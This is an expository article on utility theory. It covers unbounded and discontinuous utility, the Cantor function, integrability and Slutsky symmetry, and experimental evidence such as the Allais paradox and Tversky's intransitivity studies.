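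Similar problems arise at the upper end. Suppose m(x) = 1, so utility is just money, and a gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Adding 1 to every prize makes the gamble better, but its expected utility is still infinite. Any chance of playing this gamble, however small, is worth more than any sure amount. Falling marginal utility alone doesn't prevent this. If m(x) = 1/x, utility is ln x, and prizes of e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, with the same probabilities, also give infinite expected utility.

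The shape of utility alone can exclude such gambles only if the total area under m is finite, which makes utility bounded. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) cites a theorem that Jean-Michel Grandmont proved in 1972 for a very general set of prizes and gambles. By this theorem, a bounded and continuous utility function exists exactly when the person's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive, satisfies independence, agrees with her ranking of sure outcomes, and is continuous in a strong sense. Continuity here means that if each gamble in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed gamble, so is the gamble that the sequence approaches, and likewise for "at most as good". An unbounded utility function can still be useful in practice. Castagnoli and Li Calzi regard it as a shortcut, because any realistic set of prizes has a smallest and a largest member,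 and on such a set the usual formulas are bounded.

### A threshold

Suppose a woman owes 1,000, and her lender will take her van if she can't pay. If she has x in money, her utility is x when x is less than 1,000, and x + 500 when x is 1,000 or more. Her marginal utility is 1 everywhere except at 1,000, where it does not exist because her utility jumps by 500.

Integrating her marginal utility gives u(x) = x, the utility function of someone who cares only about average payoffs. Such a person would prefer a certain 900 to an even chance of 300 or 1,000. The debtor is indifferent between them, because the gamble has an expected utility of (300 + 1,500)/2 = 900.

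Her expected utility equals her average payoff plus 500 times the probability of reaching 1,000. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008) show in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* that, in general, adding the overall probabilities of success and failure to an expected utility model is equivalent to using a discontinuous utility function.

Some gambles have no certainty equivalent for the debtor. An even chance of 600 or 1,000 has an expected utility of 1,050. Every amount below 1,000 has a utility below 1,000, and 1,000 has a utility of 1,500, so she prefers the gamble to 999.99 but prefers 1,000 to the gamble. Her preferences violate Grandmont's strong continuity condition, but they satisfy the weaker condition in Bonanno's version of the axioms, which concerns mixtures of the best and worst outcomes, so she still maximises expected utility.

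Where people have such thresholds is an empirical question. Researchers often assume one at zero, the border between winning and losing, because it helps explain several observed patterns of choice. Diecidue, Levy and Van De Ven (2015) ran two experiments designed to detect this jump, reported in *No aspiration to win?*, and found no support for it, even with simple lotteries. Their result isn't evidence against thresholds that exist for a practical reason, such as a debt.

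### The Cantor function

A utility function can also rise by more than the integral of its derivative even if it has no jumps. The standard example is the Cantor function C(x), which rises continuously from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 on the middle third of the remaining left-hand piece and 3/4 on the middle third of the remaining right-hand piece, and the pattern continues forever. The flat stretches have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative of C is zero almost everywhere and its integral is 0.

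Two people have utilities x and x + C(x), for amounts x between 0 and 1. Both have a marginal utility of 1 almost everywhere. Each can choose between 1/3 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 2/3.

| Utility | 1/3 for certain | Even chance of 0 or 2/3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/3 | 1/3 | Indifferent |
| x + C(x) | 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 | (0 + 2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12 | 1/3 for certain |

The two people have different preferences, so knowing marginal utility almost everywhere is not enough to tell them apart. Heil (2021) explains in *Absolute Continuity and the Banach–Zaretsky Theorem* that a function that never falls has a derivative almost everywhere, and that the area under this derivative is at most the function's total rise. The area is smaller than the rise for x + C(x), where the area is 1 and the rise is 2, and for the debtor between 0 and 2,000, where the area is 2,000 and the rise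 is 2,500.

The area equals the rise on every interval exactly when the function is absolutely continuous. This means that its total rise over any finite collection of separate intervals can be made as small as we like by making their total length small enough. The Cantor function fails this test. After ten rounds of removing middle thirds, all of its rise takes place within the 1,024 remaining intervals, which have a total length of about 0.017.

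If we stop the Cantor construction after ten rounds and spread the rise evenly over the remaining intervals, we get an ordinary marginal utility function, equal to about 58.7 on 1.7% of the range and 1 elsewhere. Its utility function is extremely close to x + C(x), so no experiment could show that a real person has a Cantor-type utility. The example matters for the theory because it shows that an economist who starts from m also has to assume that utility is the area under m.

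That assumption holds automatically in two common situations. In the first, utility never falls and has a finite derivative at every point, without exception. In the second, the person is risk averse, so her utility function is concave. A concave function is absolutely continuous on every closed interval that excludes the endpoints of its domain, so it can have kinks there but no jumps or Cantor-type rises. The person with utility x + C(x) is not risk averse throughout, because she would prefer an even chance of 1/3 or 1 to a certain 2/3.

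### Marginal utility as a measure

One can represent the jump and the Cantor-type rise by treating marginal utility as a measure, which assigns a number to each interval of wealth instead of each point. The number is the utility that the person gains by crossing the interval:

μ(a, b] = u(b) − u(a).

Where u is absolutely continuous, μ is the area under m. At a jump, μ assigns a positive amount of utility to a single point. When u is the Cantor function, μ spreads the utility over a set of length zero without giving a positive amount to any single point.

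Every measure that assigns a finite amount to each closed interval determines a utility function, up to a constant. Conversely, every utility function that never falls determines exactly one such measure, if we adopt the convention that reaching a threshold counts as crossing it.

Meyer's method of ranking gambles without u still works with a small change. For a gamble X whose outcomes lie between a and b,

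expected utility = u(b) − ∫ P(X < x) dμ(x).

The formula uses the chance of getting less than x, where the earlier version used the chance of getting x or less. The difference matters at a jump, because someone who ends up with exactly 1,000 has paid her debt. If the debtor has an even chance of 300 or 1,000, and b = 1,000, she has a 50% chance of missing both the 700 units of ordinary utility between 300 and 1,000 and the lump of 500. Her expected shortfall is 350 + 250 = 600, so her expected utility is 1,500 − 600 = 900, as before.

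Measures don't help with the spike 1/x² at zero. A measure with this density would assign an infinite amount to every interval that starts at zero, so zero would still have no finite utility.

### A benchmark in place of a utility

If utility is bounded and not constant, we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi then read expected utility as LiCalzi and Sorato did seven years later for the saver with an uncertain retirement target. Let V be a random amount that falls at or below x with probability u(x), and let it be independent of the gamble X. Then

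expected utility of X = P(X ≥ V).

The person ranks gambles by their chance of doing at least as well as the benchmark V. If V has a probability density, that density is her marginal utility.

Over the range from −100 to 100, the utility of the person with the kink rises by 300, 200 of it below zero. Her benchmark V is therefore a loss with probability 2/3 and a gain with probability 1/3, spread evenly within each part. An even chance of gaining or losing 100 beats this benchmark half the time. A sure loss of 25 also does, because V lies between −100 and −25 with probability 150/300. The debtor's benchmark, over the range from 0 to 2,000, is exactly 1,000 with probability 20% and otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.

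On this reading, the difference u(y) − u(x) is the probability that the benchmark lies above x but no higher than y. A risk-averse person has concave utility, so her marginal utility falls and low values of the benchmark are more likely than high ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this a pessimistic benchmark. But a low benchmark is also easier to beat, so "pessimistic" can only refer to the alternative she compares her gamble with.

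They suggest that the benchmark might be what she could get by walking away from the decision, a minimum she needs but doesn't know exactly, or the kind of prize someone in her position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these interpretations fully convinces them. The uncertain minimum seems the easiest to apply, and it fits the saver well. For most other people, the benchmark is probably just a convenient way to describe their choices.

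The equivalence also requires the benchmark to be independent of the gamble. Suppose a man judges his investments by whether he does at least as well as his neighbour, whose shares pay 0 or 2 depending on a coin toss. If he buys the same shares, he always matches her. If he buys shares that pay 0 or 2 on a different coin, then only 75% of the time does he do at least as well. His two options have identical payoffs and probabilities, so every utility function of money gives them the same expected utility, yet he prefers the first. Castagnoli and Li Calzi see this as an advantage, because allowing the benchmark to depend on the gamble leads to some well-known alternatives to expected utility.

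### Utility densities

In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas calls the derivative of a utility function scaled from 0 to 1 a "utility density". A uniform density represents risk neutrality, where only the average payoff matters. A density proportional to exp(−γx) gives constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). As γ grows, this density concentrates at the lowest outcome and approaches an impulse, so the utility function approaches a single jump. A density proportional to 1/x gives logarithmic utility, but only between two positive, finite limits, because the area under 1/x is infinite both near zero and as x goes to infinity.

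Abbas and Matheson's *Utility–Probability Duality* uses the same mathematics without assuming a benchmark. It keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, in which the scaled utility of an outcome is the chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that a person would consider equally good. This keeps her beliefs about what will happen separate from her preferences about what she gets, and she doesn't need to have a target in mind.

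Abbas also uses the analogy to estimate utilities from incomplete information. Among the densities that fit what an analyst knows about a person, he recommends the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread. If the analyst knows only how the person ranks five outcomes, the outcomes get utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the analyst knows only the range of possible amounts of money, the utility function is a straight line.

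These two recommendations can conflict. Suppose the five outcomes are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 dollars. The ranking alone gives 3 dollars a utility of 0.75, so the person would be indifferent between 3 dollars for certain and a 75% chance of 1,000. The straight line gives 3 dollars a utility of 0.003. Both are consistent with her preferring more money to less, so the analyst would have to ask her about gambles to find out which, if either, was right.

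## Marginal utilities of several goods that belong to no utility function

If a person cares about only one good, an economist can find her utility by adding up her marginal utility from zero to the amount she has. If she cares about two goods, there are many routes from one bundle to another, and the total may depend on the route. If it does, no utility function has those marginal utilities.

### Around the unit square

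Suppose a person has x units of one good and y units of another. Her marginal utility is 1 for the first good and 1 + x for the second. Together these form a field, (1, 1 + x), which assigns a pair of numbers to every bundle. Both marginal utilities are positive, and the second good is worth more to her when she has more of the first, as butter might be to someone with more bread.

Suppose she starts with nothing and ends with one unit of each good. If she gets the first good first, she gains 1 from it and then 2 from the second good, a total of 3. If she gets the second good first, she gains 1 from each, a total of 2. For a utility function u to have these marginal utilities, u(1, 1) − u(0, 0) would have to equal both 3 and 2. Going around the unit square by adding the first good, adding the second, removing the first and removing the second gives a total gain of 1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 1. For any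 utility function the total would be 0, because the path ends where it starts.

Let P be the marginal utility of the first good and Q that of the second. If both come from a smooth utility function, then

∂P/∂y = ∂Q/∂x,

because each side is the same second derivative of u. In the example the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. For smooth fields defined for all non-negative amounts, equal cross-derivatives are also sufficient for a utility function to exist, because the gain around any rectangle is the integral of ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y over its area. With n goods there is one such equation for each pair. (For finitely many options, the corresponding condition is that the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.)

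### An order but no ranking of gambles

Dividing both marginal utilities by 1 + x gives (1/(1 + x), 1). These are the marginal utilities of

v(x, y) = ln(1 + x) + y.

The multiplier 1/(1 + x) is an integrating factor, which turns a field that belongs to no function into a field that belongs to one. It changes both marginal utilities in the same proportion, so it preserves their ratio, which determines which small exchanges the person will accept. The function v therefore has the same indifference curves as the original field and represents her preference between sure bundles.

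With two goods, every reasonably smooth field of positive marginal utilities has an integrating factor. The ratio of marginal utilities gives the slope of the indifference curve through each bundle, and we can trace the whole curve by following the slope. These curves never cross, so we can number them. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, numbers each curve by the point where it meets a fixed ray from the origin. For example, if the ray contains the bundles with equal amounts of both goods, a bundle that is as good as three units of each has a utility of 3.

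These numbers are only ordinal, so they don't determine how she chooses between gambles. Suppose she can have either (0, 1) for certain or an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 1).

| Source of the utilities | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original field, first good first | 0 | 1 | 3 | Gamble |
| Original field, second good first | 0 | 1 | 2 | Indifferent |
| ln(1 + x) + y | 0 | 1 | 1.69 | (0, 1) for certain |
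| (1 + x)·exp(y) | 1 | 2.72 | 5.44 | Gamble |

The first two rows use the same marginal utilities but give different answers. The last two functions rank all sure bundles the same way, since (1 + x)·exp(y) is the exponential of v, but they also give different answers about the gamble. Finding an integrating factor therefore isn't enough to evaluate the gamble.

Vilfredo Pareto used both kinds of condition in the 1890s. In 1892 he wrote that total utility exists if some function has the given marginal utilities of two goods as its derivatives. George Stigler and John Chipman later considered this a mistake, because an order over two goods requires no condition. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, defends Pareto, arguing that he believed marginal utility was a measurable quantity and wanted a total that didn't depend on the path. This interpretation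 is more plausible than a simple error, because Pareto correctly stated in the last part of the same series of articles that the two-good case needs no condition if utility is only ordinal. A function that reproduces the marginal utilities themselves is unique up to an added constant, so it would also rank gambles, though Pareto was not discussing them.

### Three goods and a cycle

With three goods, even the order can fail. Let the marginal utilities of goods x, y and z be

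(1 + y, 1 + z, 1 + x).

If the person has only two of the goods, an integrating factor exists and we can compare one unit of each:

- With only x and y, her utility can be x + ln(1 + y), so she prefers a unit of x (utility 1) to a unit of y (0.69).
- With only x and z, it can be ln(1 + x) + z, so she prefers a unit of z to a unit of x.
- With only y and z, it can be y + ln(1 + z), so she prefers a unit of y to a unit of z.

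She therefore prefers x to y, z to x and y to z, and no utility function can represent a cycle.

Suppose she has one unit of y and gradually swaps it for x. When she has t units of x and 1 − t of y, her marginal utility is 2 − t for x and 1 for y, so she gains from every small swap until the exchange is complete. The same is true when she swaps x for z and then z for y. She ends up with the unit of y she started with, even though she gained from every exchange. Multiplying all three marginal utilities by a positive factor would change the size of her gains but could not turn any of them into a loss, so there is no integrating factor.

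Hosoya uses a requirement that Jean Ville introduced in 1946, that a path made up entirely of improvements may not return to its starting point. He proves that, for a broad class of fields, a field meets this requirement if and only if some utility function has the same exchange ratios. He connects the requirement to an argument in Samuelson (1950), *The problem of integrability in utility theory*, about a consumer who is indifferent between a first bundle and a second, between the second and a third, and between the third and a smaller version of the first. Paul Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated", because a trader could offer her these three exchanges in turn and leave her with less of everything.

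To test for an integrating factor directly, we need the curl of the field. If the marginal utilities are (P, Q, R), the curl is

(∂R/∂y − ∂Q/∂z, ∂P/∂z − ∂R/∂x, ∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y).

The curl's three components measure the differences between cross-derivatives. If they are all zero, the field belongs to a utility function as it stands. For an integrating factor to exist, the field only needs to be perpendicular to its curl, meaning that the products of their corresponding components sum to zero. This condition is necessary because a field with an integrating factor has the form μ∇u, where ∇u is the vector of derivatives of u. Its curl is the cross product of ∇μ and ∇u, which is perpendicular to ∇u and therefore to the field.

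In our example the curl is (−1, −1, −1) everywhere, and the sum of the products is −(3 + x + y + z), which is never zero for non-negative amounts. With two goods the condition always holds, because if we add a third good that has no effect on anything, the curl points in the direction of that good, where the field has no component.

With ten goods, the condition amounts to 36 independent equations at every bundle. Hosoya proves that, with three or more goods, the fields that satisfy it are "nowhere dense", so any field that satisfies it has others arbitrarily close to it that don't. This doesn't show that real people violate the condition, since a person who thinks about her trade-offs may notice the cycles and remove them. But an economist who assumes a utility function for many goods is assuming much more than one who assumes it for two.

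A cycle can also prevent a person from finding the best affordable bundle. Suppose each of the three goods costs 1 and she has 3 to spend. Her marginal utilities are proportional to the prices only at (1, 1, 1), so she should stop there. But if she knows only her current marginal utilities and keeps making small exchanges that seem to be improvements, she could circle (1, 1, 1) forever without spending more than 3. Hosoya shows that every such process leads to the best bundle, in a suitable sense of stability, exactly when her behaviour is consistent with maximising a utility function.

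### The integrability problem

In economics, the integrability problem is to find a utility function behind a person's exchange ratios or purchases. Giovanni Antonelli, an Italian engineer, was probably the first to pose it, in a privately circulated monograph of 1886. According to HET Website's *Giovanni Battista Antonelli*, Pareto had probably read a borrowed copy of the monograph by 1891 but never cited it, and it remained obscure until Herman Wold and Samuelson revived it in the 1940s.

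The mathematician Vito Volterra raised the problem again in *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (Volterra, 1906), his review of Pareto's *Manual of Political Economy*. He observed that with two goods there are infinitely many integrating factors, so indifference curves don't determine utility. With three or more goods there may be no integrating factor, and he thought Pareto should have examined this case more closely. Pareto had already done so in an earlier article, with an argument about closed cycles that Volterra would have liked to see reproduced. Volterra also noted that the problem disappears if the marginal utility of each good depends only on the amount of that good, the case Pareto emphasised.

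In the French edition of 1909, Pareto tried to do without the condition by relating it to the order in which people consume goods. In our first example, someone could get 3 from consuming the first good before the second and 2 from the reverse order. But then the two sequences are different outcomes, and a utility function could give them different values. The order of consumption also doesn't help with the trader's victim, who consumes nothing between trades.

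Samuelson had hoped to base the theory of demand on the weak axiom of revealed preference, a condition about pairs of bundles. Under this axiom, a consumer who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another never buys the second when she could have afforded the first. Hosoya cites a 1960 example by David Gale, with three goods, in which demand satisfies the weak axiom but cannot be derived from any utility function.

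### Slutsky symmetry

We can't observe marginal utilities in a shop, but we can observe how purchases respond to prices and income. Let x_i be the amount of good i that a consumer buys, p_j the price of good j, and m her income. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j·∂x_i/∂m.

The first term is the effect of a higher price of good j on her purchases of good i. The second adds the effect of giving her just enough extra income to afford her old bundle. If good i is coffee and good j is tea, S_ij is the effect of the price of tea on her purchases of coffee after this compensation. Symmetry means S_ij = S_ji, so the price of coffee has the same compensated effect on her purchases of tea.

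This is the condition of equal cross-derivatives again, with prices in place of goods. Consider the smallest income that keeps the consumer at a given utility. If the price of coffee rises slightly, this income must rise by the price increase times the amount of coffee she buys. Her compensated purchases are therefore the derivatives of a single function of prices, so their cross-derivatives must be equal. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) gives a similar example for a firm. If a higher price of fertiliser makes a profit-maximising firm buy more caviar, then a higher price of caviar must make it buy more fertiliser.

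Eugen Slutsky proved in 1915 that the integrability conditions are necessary for demand to come from a utility function, as *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian Theorem* recounts. Samuelson says that economists forgot the paper, which appeared in an Italian journal, during the First World War. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved a converse in 1971, in a paper reprinted in Uzawa's *Preference, Production and Capital* (1989). Border (2003) sets out their theorem in *The "Integrability Problem"*. The theorem assumes that the consumer spends her whole income, that her demand is differentiable, and that the effect of income on her purchases stays within certain bounds. If her Slutsky matrix is also symmetric and negative semidefinite, her purchases maximise a utility function defined on the bundles that she would buy at some prices and income.

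Negative semidefiniteness means, among other things, that a compensated rise in the price of a good never makes her buy more of it. This condition rules out cases where a utility function exists but she isn't maximising it. For example, if her utility were (x² + y²)/2 and both goods cost 1, her marginal utilities at (1, 1) would be proportional to the prices, but (1, 1) is the worst bundle she could buy for 2.

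Border also explains how to recover the utility function from demand, and the method works for the field (1, 1 + x). Let the first good cost p < 1 and the second cost 1. If the person can afford it, she buys the first good until 1/(1 + x) = p, so x = 1/p − 1. Suppose she buys the bundle (x, y), which costs y + x/(1 + x). If p now rises to 1, the extra income that would keep her equally well off is the area under her demand curve between the two prices, ln(1 + x) − x/(1 + x). Her total income would then be ln(1 + x) + y. At a price of 1 she buys none of the first good, so she would spend all of this income on the second good, and ln(1 + x) + y units of it are as good for her as the original bundle.

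The method thus recovers v, the same function the integrating factor gave. An economist who saw only her purchases could not discover the assumed marginal utilities, 1 and 1 + x, because her purchases depend on them only through their ratio.

### Testing symmetry

Samuelson recalls that when he entered the field, Henry Schultz was already trying to verify such conditions with econometric methods. The usual approach since then has been to fit a formula for demand to data on prices, incomes and purchases, and then check whether imposing symmetry makes the fit significantly worse. Gunsilius and Sithole (2025), in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*, list tests of this kind going back to Anton Barten's in 1967, and object that such tests can't distinguish a violation of symmetry from a badly chosen formula.

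A small example shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a consumer buys two goods in the amounts

x₁ = 40 − 10p₁ + 2p₁p₂ and x₂ = 40 − 10p₂ + p₁²,

and spends the rest of her income on a third good with a price of 1. Income has no effect on her purchases of the first two, and both cross-effects are 2p₁, so her demand is perfectly symmetric. An economist observes her when both prices are 1, when only p₁ has risen to 2, and when only p₂ has. The rise in p₁ increases x₂ from 31 to 34, and the rise in p₂ increases x₁ from 32 to 34. If the economist assumes that demand is linear in prices, he will estimate cross-effects of 3 and 2 and wrongly conclude that no utility function exists.

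More flexible methods have a different problem, because people with the same income who face the same prices still buy different things. Kono (2025), in *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry*, showed that a population's average Slutsky matrix is not enough to test whether the individual matrices are symmetric. Other economists conjectured that no test was possible without restrictive assumptions about how people differ.

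Gunsilius and Sithole show that the conjecture is false. They use the whole distribution of purchases, including how much of one good people buy when they buy a given amount of another. From this they derive an equation that must hold for every pair of goods if everyone's Slutsky matrix is symmetric. The equation corrects for the fact that different people buy the given amount when a price changes. The result requires prices to be uncorrelated with unobserved differences in taste, once the economist has controlled for observed characteristics and the unexplained part of income. The equation is necessary but not sufficient for symmetry, because it compares average effects among people who buy the same amounts of both goods, and opposite asymmetries within such a group could cancel out.

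## People's choices between gambles

Economists test Slutsky symmetry with records of what people buy. They and psychologists have also looked for utility functions by asking people to choose between gambles. Maurice Allais's questions of this kind in 1953 challenged expected utility, while Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment challenged the more basic assumption that people have a stable order of preference.

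### The Allais paradox

Allais asked his readers to imagine choosing between A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. They choose A because it makes them rich for certain, and D because a 10% chance of winning looks much the same as an 11% chance, while 500 million is far more than 100 million.

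For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0), and subtracting 0.89·u(0) gives

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100).

These two results contradict each other. The argument uses only the utilities of three outcomes, so it holds even if the utility function has kinks or jumps.

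A person who prefers A to B and D to C violates the independence axiom, but her preferences can still be complete and transitive. She might rank the options A, B, D, C, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent that order. These numbers cannot be probability-weighted averages of the prizes' utilities.

### How common the paradox is

Choosing A and D violates expected utility, and so does choosing B and C. People who make occasional mistakes will sometimes choose each pair, so the evidence for the paradox is that A and D is much more common. In Conlisk's 1989 experiment with large imaginary prizes, 43.6% of 236 people chose A and D, and 6.8% chose B and C. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 58.7% of 75 people chose the equivalents of A and D, and nobody chose the equivalents of B and C.

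Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the Allais paradox is fragile. It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the highest, and when the experimenter lists the probabilities directly instead of describing each gamble in stages. Blavatskyy and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with small prizes, in which only 4 of 79 people violated expected utility in either direction when the prizes were imaginary, and 6 of 74 when they were real.

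The paradox can reverse, so that choosing B and C becomes the more common violation. To get from A to B, Allais took 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize, then added 10 to the chance of the highest prize and 1 to the chance of winning nothing. The reversal tends to occur when experimenters split these points evenly between the highest prize and winning nothing.

Allais also described a common-ratio effect, in which people change their choice between two gambles when the chance of winning each one falls by the same factor. An expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice in both cases. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) examined 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations and found that this effect also depends systematically on the design.

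### Weighting probabilities

We can keep a utility function for outcomes if we let people weight probabilities. In rank-dependent utility, a gamble X with outcomes between a and b has the value

u(a) + ∫ u'(x)·w(P(X > x)) dx,

with the integral running from a to b. The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. As in Meyer's method, each small step in wealth is worth u'(x)dx, but the person now multiplies it by the weight of her chance of getting past that step. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

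The weights apply to the chance of getting more than x because weighting each outcome separately leads to absurd choices. Suppose that w(0.10) = 0.15 and a gamble offers ten slightly different prizes, all just under 100 and each with a probability of 10%. Weighted separately, the prizes would have a total weight of 1.5, so a person with u(x) = x would prefer the gamble to a certain 100.

Rank-dependent utility can accommodate the Allais choices. Let w(0.10) = 0.15, w(0.11) = 0.16 and w(0.99) = 0.95, and let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. The values are then:

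- A: 1
- B: 0.95 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.98
- C: 0.16 × 1 = 0.16
- D: 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18

The person prefers A to B and D to C. This is possible because going from 99% to certainty adds 0.05 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.01. The reversed paradox requires the last step to certainty to add less weight than the corresponding step lower down, so a weighting function that explains Allais's version need not explain the reversal.

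Under this model, the results with small prizes are also weaker support for expected utility than they seem. If the prizes keep Allais's proportions and are small enough for utility to be roughly proportional to money, the utilities are 0, 1 and 5. With the same weights, B is worth 1.55 and D is worth 0.75, so the person chooses B and D. Expected utility predicts the same choices, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish the two theories.

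Under expected utility, a person is risk averse exactly when her utility function is concave. This need not be true under rank-dependent utility. Suppose that u(x) = x and w(p) = p². She then values a chance p of winning 100, and otherwise nothing, at 100p², so an even chance is worth 25 to her. She is very risk averse, yet her marginal utility is constant, so Arrow and Pratt's measure A(x) is zero everywhere. An economist who assumed expected utility would conclude that her utility function was √x, because that function also gives a certainty equivalent of 100p² for every gamble of this kind. He would need a different kind of gamble to discover his mistake, such as an even chance of 100 or 200. She would value it at 125, while someone who maximised the expected value of √x would value it at about 146.

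Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, gave separate axioms for the shape of the utility function u and the shape of the probability weighting function w. He wanted utility to have a meaning independent of risk, so that the same function could be used for both gambles and judgements of welfare. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes one way to measure such a function. If a person's preference for 100 dollars over 40 is as strong as her preference for 40 over nothing, then the utility of 40 is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100. Expected utility implies that she values an even chance of 0 or 100 at exactly 40. If she would sell that gamble for 30, Wakker's approach keeps her utility function unchanged and gives the even chance of winning 100 a weight below one half.

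This separation requires that she can compare the strengths of her preferences, and many economists since Pareto have denied that people can do this. If she can, the curvature of u describes how much she values additional money, and both u and w are needed to describe her attitude to risk.

### Tversky's gambles

Rank-dependent utility still gives each gamble one number, so it implies transitive preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for people whose choices would go in a circle. He used five gambles, each paying a single prize or nothing. The last column of the table shows how often one subject, Student 1, chose each gamble over the one in the next row. For the last gamble, it shows how often he chose it over the first.

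| Prize | Chance of winning | Average payoff | Student 1's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 | 75% |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 | 85% |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 | 80% |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 | 85% |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 | 85% |

Tversky showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc instead of as a number, which made small differences in chance harder to judge than differences in prize. He expected some students to ignore the chance of winning when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and to base their choice on it when the gambles were far apart.

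Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who favoured the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but favoured the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one. In five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The experiment can't show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected the participants this way, but the selection doesn't create cycles in their later choices.

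Student 1's log-odds add up to about 7.7 around the loop in the table, but with Bradley–Terry scores they would add up to zero. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, which says that if someone chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, she chooses X over Z at least half the time. Tversky found the violation statistically significant for five of them.

Student 4 said he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

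Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It resembles the lexicographic ranking of jobs by safety and then pay, except that it ignores differences smaller than some threshold in the first attribute. The threshold makes the preference intransitive, because several negligible differences can add up to one that matters. In line with this explanation, 13 of another 36 students met Tversky's screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances.

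Ignoring small differences is an extreme case of a more general rule, in which a person compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this rule always gives transitive preferences only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. The person then makes the same choices as if they had given each option a total score and picked the higher one. With two attributes, such as a prize and the chance of winning it, it is enough to convert both differences in the same way, up to a change of units.

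### Preferences that change between choices

A person's choices can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive on every occasion. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and, given two places to meet her student, always chooses the nearer one. Her ranking of places A, B and C by distance changes with the day, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

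To test for transitive preferences that may change, Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality:

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

If a person's preferences are always transitive, she prefers X to Z whenever she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. She holds both of those preferences at least P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − 1 of the time, so P(X over Z) must be at least that large. With five options or fewer, any choice rates that satisfy all such inequalities can come from a mixture of transitive orders.

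Student 1 chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time. He should then have chosen the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 30% of the time, or 6 times out of 20, but he chose it only 3 times. He violated six of the 20 inequalities, but Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance could easily account for violations of this size (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the inequalities significantly.

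They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with larger prizes and two new sets of gambles. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the sets. The test was moderately sensitive, detecting 76.6% of violations in simulations that drew choice rates at random from outside the permitted region.

These results are consistent with a student having a utility function on each occasion, but the function may change between occasions. If his true choice rates form a majority cycle, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them, even if his preferences are transitive each time he chooses.

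In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming", but objected that the triangle inequality can miss intransitive people. Suppose someone goes through all three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three preferences. She is intransitive in every round, yet her choice rates satisfy the inequality (0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98) and are almost the same as the professor's.

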